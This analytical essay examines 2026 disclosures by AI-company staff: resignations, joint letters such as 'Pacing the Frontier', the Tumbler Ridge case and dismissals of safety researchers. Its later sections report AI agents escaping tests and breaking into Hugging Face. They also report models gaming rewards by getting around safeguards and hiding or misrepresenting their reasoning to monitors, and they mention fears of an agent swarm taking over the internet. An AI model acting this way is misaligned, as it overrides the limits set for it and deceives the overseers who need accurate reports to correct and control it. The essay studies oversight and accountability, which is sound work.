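Reuters did not identify its source, so outsiders can't tell whether that person had complained internally or faced any consequences. The document made the source's identity almost irrelevant. Readers didn't have to understand how a model works, and few needed persuading that the rules on children were wrong. On the same day, Reuters also published the story of a cognitively impaired man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real, and some of the outrage was surely about him.

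Leaked documents don't always get such a response. A month earlier, *Business Insider* had published internal xAI documents about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. Some staff worried about signing away permanent rights to their likenesses. By late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, neither xAI nor Elon Musk had publicly responded.

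## Case reports, 2026: resignations and collective letters

Few of the AI employees who spoke publicly under their own names in 2026 provided documents. Most said that, in their judgement, the companies were taking too much risk, and many did so with their employer's approval. Outsiders had to work out how much of what they heard was new information.

### Two resignations in February

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within one week that February. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he and others at the company found it hard to act on their values under pressure, but he gave no example that outsiders could check.

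Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the *New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that OpenAI would face growing pressure to exploit what they had said. The company had already announced the advertisements, so she was not disclosing a secret, but she suggested alternatives, such as charging business customers more to pay for everyone else's free access.

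Sharma and Hitzig both gave up sought-after jobs, and neither based their case on an internal complaint that managers had rejected. Sharma's letter drew roughly a million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but it didn't point officials to any decision they could investigate. Hitzig's essay did, because it was about advertising in chatbots, which legislators can restrict.

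### Google and OpenAI staff on military AI

Later that month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a firm out of military work. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses. More than 160 people at Google had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total for both companies at nearly a thousand. The organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous.

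The signatories thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Google's staff had learned from Project Maven that acting alone had limits, because other contractors continued the project without Google. If both companies refused, the Pentagon would have fewer companies to turn to.

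OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that Altman later admitted the company had rushed it, and that OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The employees may have contributed to that change, and customers may have too. The QuitGPT campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action against ChatGPT, and it held a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March.

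Altman also said he was surprised that many critics seemed to have "more faith in unelected tech executives" than in government officials. He had a point, because the signatories were asking executives to refuse an elected government. But voters had little say either way while officials and executives settled the limits in contract negotiations. The letter helped voters learn which two uses were in dispute, so they could at least raise the issue with their representatives.

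### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff from across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

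Their only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The 1,134 AI staff wanted the US government to make sure that a way to slow down AI would exist if people needed it later, but they did not ask anyone to pause (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They didn't specify the tools, which could include methods for checking how much computing power a company is using, or an agreement on which test results should trigger a slowdown.

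The list grew from 1,134 signatories on the first day to 1,171 soon afterwards, and Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

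ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day arguing that putting powerful AI in everyone's hands would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. So *Pacing the Frontier* was an authorised statement for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI but closer to dissent for the 62 signatories at Meta.

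### Whether a permitted statement is disclosure

Critics can fairly say that the signatories revealed no test result, incident or management decision at their companies that the public didn't already know about. OpenAI itself had announced the break-in, and Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor.

The companies may also have had commercial reasons to endorse the request. If every company had to slow down at once, the leading ones would keep their advantage. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese article on the petition, reports the suspicion that leading firms hoped to change the rules through regulation. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and noted that officials had already restricted both companies' newest models that year. A company facing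 such restrictions might well prefer an international system that it helps to design.

This suspicion explains the companies' endorsements better than it explains some of the signatures. Meta's chief scientist signed, even though Meta was trying to catch up and a rule that preserved its rivals' lead would have hurt it. A slowdown would also delay the leading companies' revenue. But the companies gave up nothing by endorsing a request for tools that nobody had built, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit.

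Supporters can reply that the statement, unlike a test result, helped create common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need a way to coordinate. Without it, a thousand engineers may each worry privately but think that their colleagues would see them as cranks if they spoke up.

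The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what a whole group does. In a group of ten worried employees, one might speak even if nobody else has, another once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. All ten would end up speaking. But if the person who needed one predecessor needed two instead, the first employee would speak and nobody would follow. Outsiders would conclude that the company had only one disgruntled employee, though its staff were almost exactly as worried as before. A joint statement avoids this problem because employees can sign it before any of them has to speak publicly.

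Speaking publicly may also make it easier for the next employee to do so. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer put their names to a public statement about losing control of AI. But the 2024 signatories were challenging their employer, while those at OpenAI who signed in 2026 were supporting its stated position. Even so, nearly a quarter of the people who signed the 2026 statement on its first day withheld their names. An engineer can sign a letter that the company endorses and still have good reason to fear saying that the company skipped a safety test.

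*Pacing the Frontier* discloses what employees believe but tells the public very little about what their companies have done. The signatories could have gone further without revealing trade secrets, for example by describing the results that would make them want to slow down. According to the AI Daily Brief, some safety advocates felt vindicated, while others thought the signatories were still soft-pedalling.

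### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He spent most of three years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2026. On the evening of 8 September in California (9 September on the east coast), he announced his resignation in seven posts on X.

He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, had absorbed it, but felt they had to win the race themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press would "express fear privately".

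Coxon's remark about private fear was his main factual claim, because only an insider could report it. The rest was largely opinion. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he wasn't exposing secrets about what industry leaders believe. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. This is a first-hand observation that other staff can confirm or dispute.

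Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic soon backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger's remarks about extinction and Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence were a reply to Coxon's posts. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods to nudge them toward better behaviour.

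paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post, argues that these replies turned one person's claim into a disclosure. That is right as far as beliefs go, since readers no longer had to take Coxon's word for what people at Anthropic thought. The replies are much weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct, because close colleagues can share the same mistake. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is a personal estimate. It is nonetheless higher than the usual view in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, without a ten-year limit.

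Hubinger's statement about the missing plan may prove more useful than his estimate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan points out that it would have to describe its risks in a prospectus. Investors and regulators can compare that description with what the company's head of alignment science said publicly in September.

Some people thought Coxon should have stayed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether he could have done more good by helping Anthropic from within. But he had been a pretraining researcher there for only four months and probably had little influence over its strategy. He also objected to a race among several companies, which a hotline at one of them could not end. He had no documents and little reason to be sure that publicity would prevent the harm, so De George's tests would not have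 required him to speak. Davis's complicity theory fits his case better, since he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" and decided that he could not.

He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and according to Gizmodo, the posts would leave him with more career options. He did make a sacrifice, but a smaller one than Daniel Kokotajlo expected to make in 2024, when Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned.

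Critics also questioned how much he could know. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Even four months is short, and Coxon knew OpenAI much better than he knew Anthropic. Others suspected a coordinated campaign because the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive 18 minutes before the posts appeared. As paddo replies, anyone who leaves with a message may arrange a press embargo. The embargo shows that Coxon wanted attention, which he never hid, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

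The first post received 169 million views within five days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned.

Forlini (2026), a reporter for Fortune, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon suggested that the companies' situation might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But only governments or the companies could impose a ban, and Coxon gave the millions of people who read the posts little idea of how they could help bring one about.

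### The chief executives' calls for slower development

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

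He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside specialists, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
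3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also delay its share listing. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

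Some of the links to employees are clear. Amodei took his essay's central phrase from the July statement, which he had signed and which he linked to. The day after publishing the essay, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* presented the chief executives' calls as a sudden development following Coxon's resignation.

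The September statements weren't that sudden. In June, Anthropic had asked for an option to slow down, and in July, Altman had said that companies might have to pace development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote a blog post favouring voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the race. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon probably affected the timing of the September statements more than their content. The July signatories may have mattered more, since they showed executives that many of their own researchers would welcome a slower pace, and gave rival companies a phrase they could all use.

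Coxon and Amodei still disagreed about who should be in control. Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development should not begin "from a private company's Slack", its internal messaging system. Under Amodei's first step, Anthropic would still set its own pace while evaluators watched. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared the evaluators, are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing.

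The objection about penalties is a good one. In November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on self-improving AI. If legislators adopted them, a company that broke its promises could face penalties as well as criticism.

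Embedded evaluators could see much of what employees see, but they might have less legal freedom to talk about it, since SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover them. Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". For that to happen, the evaluators would need permission to tell the public what they find, or a law that protects them if they speak without permission.

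### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained why in *The Atlantic* at the start of October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked now that its models were so capable. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, but said the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care.

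His main example, OpenAI's failure to stop its agents going rogue during testing, was already public. He added an insider's opinion about the cause. That opinion carries some weight because he had watched the company from a job close to the people who could have acted on his concerns. His praise for his colleagues also makes a grudge less likely.

Robinson proposed more specific solutions than Sharma or Coxon had. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that no single human error can cause a disaster. For a test of hacking skills, that could mean a second barrier that works even if the sandbox fails, and someone with the authority to stop the test. Regulators already know how to inspect such arrangements in other industries, so they could act on his proposal more easily than on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

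OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It had also shelved the launch of a model that week after the model failed the company's safety tests. That shows OpenAI could hold back a product, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint, because a company can catch a dangerous model before release and still have been careless while building it.

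### Resigning alone and signing together

Resigning carries far more risk than signing a permitted statement. Coxon gave up his job and his unvested shares. An Anthropic engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so alongside the chief executive and several co-founders, and kept a salary, shares and access to the company's work. The employees who signed the February letter on military AI faced a risk between the two. They opposed contracts that their employers were negotiating, but they signed as part of a large group and could remain anonymous.

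A large group can show how widespread a view is, which one person cannot do credibly. But its members must agree on the wording, and a text that more than a thousand people and two rival companies can accept is unlikely to accuse anyone. Coxon could criticise OpenAI and Anthropic by name because he needed nobody's approval. His bluntness prompted colleagues to reply, and their replies were more informative than the statement they might have negotiated together.

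Politicians reacted faster to Coxon than to the July signatories, but mostly with remarks. The signatories asked the government for something it could grant. If it did, it would be hard to credit them, because Altman was already discussing the same tools with the White House, and officials might have been responding to a powerful company rather than to its staff.

The two kinds of speech may also help each other. Hubinger, Marks and Benton could support Coxon more safely in September because their chief executive had signed a public warning in July. Coxon attributed the response to timing, after a summer in which AI systems had repeatedly escaped from tests, so the July warning may have made little difference. An official who wanted to open an inquiry would still have needed internal records, which none of these employees had published.

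## Case reports, 2026: ignored warnings, leaks and dismissals

Other insiders in 2026 described specific decisions that officials could investigate. Most of them spoke anonymously, and several had first raised their concerns with colleagues or managers. Nearly all these cases involve OpenAI. It may have had more problems than its rivals, or its staff may have been more willing to talk to reporters.

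### OpenAI staff and the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured 27 in an attack at a family home and the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but told nobody outside the company.

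Accounts differ on who made that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and The Next Web attribute it to management, which would mean that managers overruled a warning. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group of employees itself, in which case colleagues discussed the risk and most of them were presumably not persuaded. All three rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* article.

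That article made the debate public ten days after the shooting. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) recounts that the article's sources were "people familiar with the matter", which could mean the reviewers, an executive or someone who heard about it later. The staff who wanted to call the police had already argued for it inside the company, because judging such conversations was part of their job. Outsiders can't tell whether the people who spoke to the newspaper suffered for it.

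OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, so the police would probably have learned about the account without a leak, but the public might never have learned that staff disagreed. Six days after the story appeared, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She explained that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account, but did not mention that anyone had wanted to call the police.

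OpenAI's decision is easier to criticise now than it was in June 2025. If 1,000 users describe gun violence in similar terms and one of them later attacks people, referring them all would send the police 999 false leads, many about novelists or unhappy teenagers. We also rarely hear about cases where staff wanted to report a user who turned out to be harmless. But the employees who recommended a referral had read these particular conversations, and OpenAI had options between only banning the account and calling the police. For example, it could have asked a mental health specialist to assess the case, as it now does with difficult ones.

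### How Canada and OpenAI responded

Canadian ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February, four days after the debate became public. The ministers were disappointed that the company had brought no "concrete changes", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In it, OpenAI promised to:

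- set up direct contacts with the Canadian police;
- work with the government and experts on its criteria for referring users to the police;
- direct users in distress to local helplines; and
- get better at detecting people who return after a ban, since the shooter had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it had banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and reported that the company had not answered similar questions the day before. If OpenAI had relaxed its criteria before the attack, it could have checked old bans against them and perhaps warned the police in time.

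Altman then met Solomon and British Columbia's premier, David Eby. The Tyee (2026) lists further commitments from those meetings, including reporting threats directly to the police, giving Canadian experts access to OpenAI's safety office, and reviewing accounts the company had flagged earlier. OpenAI did not specifically confirm the account review when BetaKit asked about it (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

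The leak very probably caused some of these promises, or at least brought them forward. OpenAI changed its approach to police referrals within days of ministers asking about it. The shooting would have drawn scrutiny even without the leak, but that scrutiny might have taken longer to reach this decision. As with Google's pledge on weapons, the promises depend largely on the company's willingness to keep them.

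A law could make some of them binding. On 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital safety commission. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers, take emergency measures in a crisis and publish safety plans. According to GALA, a network of law firms, the commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. OpenAI's staff had debated that question privately a year earlier.

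The bill draws on consultations that began before the shooting, and much of it concerns social media, so OpenAI's staff can't take credit for all of it. But the shooting has helped the bill's supporters make their case. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the culture minister, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee around the start of December. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the same committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulation. Canadians may therefore have to wait for the commission to say when a chatbot company should call the police.

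In September, officials reacted to a second disclosure, the *Mother Jones* article that revealed some of the shooter's conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was shocked. She asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

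This second disclosure may not have come from an employee. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article does not describe its sources. Someone at OpenAI could have provided the conversations, but investigators or lawyers might also have had copies.

### Two employees' warnings about testing

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities, and was not doing enough to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

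The *New York Times* saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. Business Standard reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees stayed anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak publicly. They had tried an internal channel first and reached people with the power to act.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, cites employees who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions. That doesn't establish that either man received the emails. In the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised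 that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

His point about channels doesn't address the employees' complaint, because they delivered their warning without trouble and objected to how executives handled it. Executives may have had a better reason than the schedule, such as confidence in the existing monitoring, and readers have seen only the newspaper's account of the emails. A large company also receives many warnings about problems that never occur. But if the summary of the reply is fair, the executives responded to a question about safety by citing the release date.

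OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in July. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, after Hugging Face had announced a breach. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-ins (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The public therefore already knew that OpenAI's systems had shown signs of trouble, but the emails revealed that people had raised concerns even earlier.

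OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours before it happened. This supports the employees and suggests that better monitoring might have prevented the breach, since 30 hours is long enough to stop a test. But a monitor is easier to build for a known incident than for an unknown one, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

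The two employees may not have been the first to be disappointed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some former employees said they were not surprised when OpenAI announced in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Their lack of surprise is weak evidence, much weaker than emails from before the event, because people often remember having expected a failure once it has happened.

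### The Senate's questions about Hugging Face

Two senators had written to Altman before the emails became public. On 9 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for records about the incident. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) lists three concerns: that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged, that the company had limited an independent audit, and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception.

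Blumenthal based these claims on company disclosures, outside audits, research and a *New York Times* article of 3 September. He also used the breach to argue for a bill that he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced a year earlier. The bill would make developers give the Energy Department information about advanced systems before deploying them.

Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the breach. In a letter to Altman, he accuses the company of knowing by May that its agents were behaving in unauthorised ways. He also alleges that in early July, OpenAI's leaders approved restarting tests "without understanding what the agents were doing" (letter quoted at length in International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026), which he called reckless.

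The employees' emails can't have prompted either letter, unless someone had shown them to the senators privately. The July breach and the published reports about it were enough to prompt them. Legislators could later use the emails to check what OpenAI had already told Congress. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had written to the company over the summer, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. When the *Times* published its story a month later, Casar and his colleagues could see that the reply had not mentioned the two warnings.

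An official can easily miss an omission like that, because a legislator who asks about an incident usually knows less than the company does. The company's reply can be accurate and still leave out the most embarrassing part. An insider who tells investigators which document is missing may help as much as one who prompts the inquiry.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed a vice president for product policy in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the company had acted on a claim that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She said the allegation was absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. She had voiced her objections inside the company, and the public heard about them only after her dismissal.

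The autumn dismissals are harder to separate from safety work. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later they published an open letter, which they addressed to three of the company's oversight and advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three give different accounts of what led to their dismissals:

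- **Korbak** was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
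- **Wang** said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and that she had reported it within minutes.

In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company was not more specific.

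Later reports said OpenAI had examined the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points to the timing of Korbak's dismissal. On 12 September, Altman had called giving outside evaluators access like an employee's "a great idea". On 29 September, Brockman signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. News that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, a contact for one such evaluator, came two days later. The three writers support AI whistleblowers and are hardly neutral, but their dates are correct. The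 dates show that OpenAI's conduct was in tension with its promises, but not whether Korbak broke a rule, because a company can welcome evaluators and still limit what its staff tell them.

The three researchers don't quite fit the usual description of a whistleblower, because neither side says they reported wrongdoing to someone who could act on it. Korbak says he was doing authorised work, while OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. The open letter was a public disclosure, but the researchers published it after they were dismissed, so it can't have been the reason.

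### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In cases like the vice president's, the employer gives a reason for the dismissal that is unrelated to the employee's concern, and outsiders have to judge whether that reason is genuine. Discrimination complaints are usually confidential, to protect both the person who complained and the person accused. OpenAI could therefore have had a proper reason to dismiss her and still be unable to publish the evidence, but an employer that invented a reason could also cite confidentiality to explain its silence.

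The researchers' alleged misconduct overlapped with their safety work. Whether Korbak leaked something to METR or briefed it properly depends on what his managers had allowed him to say, and only OpenAI and Korbak know that. The disappearing messages don't settle the question, because someone worried about hackers would use them as readily as someone hiding a leak. If the messages no longer exist, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence.

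Managers who already resent an employee's criticism could also discover a real breach by that employee and punish it more harshly than they otherwise would. A court would then have to decide what the company would have done if the employee had never complained.

Comparing employees who broke the same rule would help outsiders judge whether a company dismissed some of them for raising safety concerns. For example, suppose 50 OpenAI employees mishandled sensitive information in one year, and ten of them had raised safety concerns. If the company dismissed three of those ten and two of the other 40, the dismissal rates would be 30% and 5%, a large enough difference to need explaining. The explanation could still be innocent, since safety staff may handle more dangerous material and so commit more serious breaches. But outsiders have no such figures, and they can infer little about motive from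 three dismissals without a comparison group.

Chan reports that the researchers feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had made staff less willing to speak freely about safety. For example, if a colleague with $2 million in shares now puts the chance of dismissal at 30% instead of 10%, their expected loss rises from $200,000 to $600,000. The colleague may react this way even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, because colleagues can't see the evidence either. A clear published rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear, and OpenAI could issue one without discussing anyone's case.

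### The letter from 20 House Democrats

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and wanted him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes the letter's 11 sets of questions, which include:

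- what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal;
- whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns; and
- whether it had dismissed staff for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

The members also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. According to their letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for those models.

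The questions about other dismissals are useful because the answers could reveal a pattern that three cases can't. Casar's group could also have asked how many employees broke the same rule and kept their jobs, since even a complete list of dismissals would be hard to interpret without that number.

The letter drew directly on insiders' accounts, citing the dismissals and the *Times* story about the two employees' emails. The link between disclosure and official attention is as clear here as when senators wrote to Altman in 2024. But the letter's power was limited because the Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not issue subpoenas on their own. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer, but even a prompt and full reply would reach the public only if the company or the members chose to release it.

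### The Axios report of 24 November

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

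The sources gave two main technical reasons:

1. **Cheating for rewards.** Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward in ways their developers didn't intend, such as by getting around a safeguard.
2. **Hidden reasoning.** Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning so that monitors can look for signs of trouble. The most advanced internal models sometimes do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or write a misleading version for the monitors.

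Employees also told Mills that they feared their companies would choose profit over safety, and that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Readers can check some of this. An unreleased version of Claude was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic has stronger models than the ones it sells. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI itself reported, in a published assessment, that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Senior staff at both companies have expressed similar worries under their own names. Evan Hubinger, for example, wrote in September that development was becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe.

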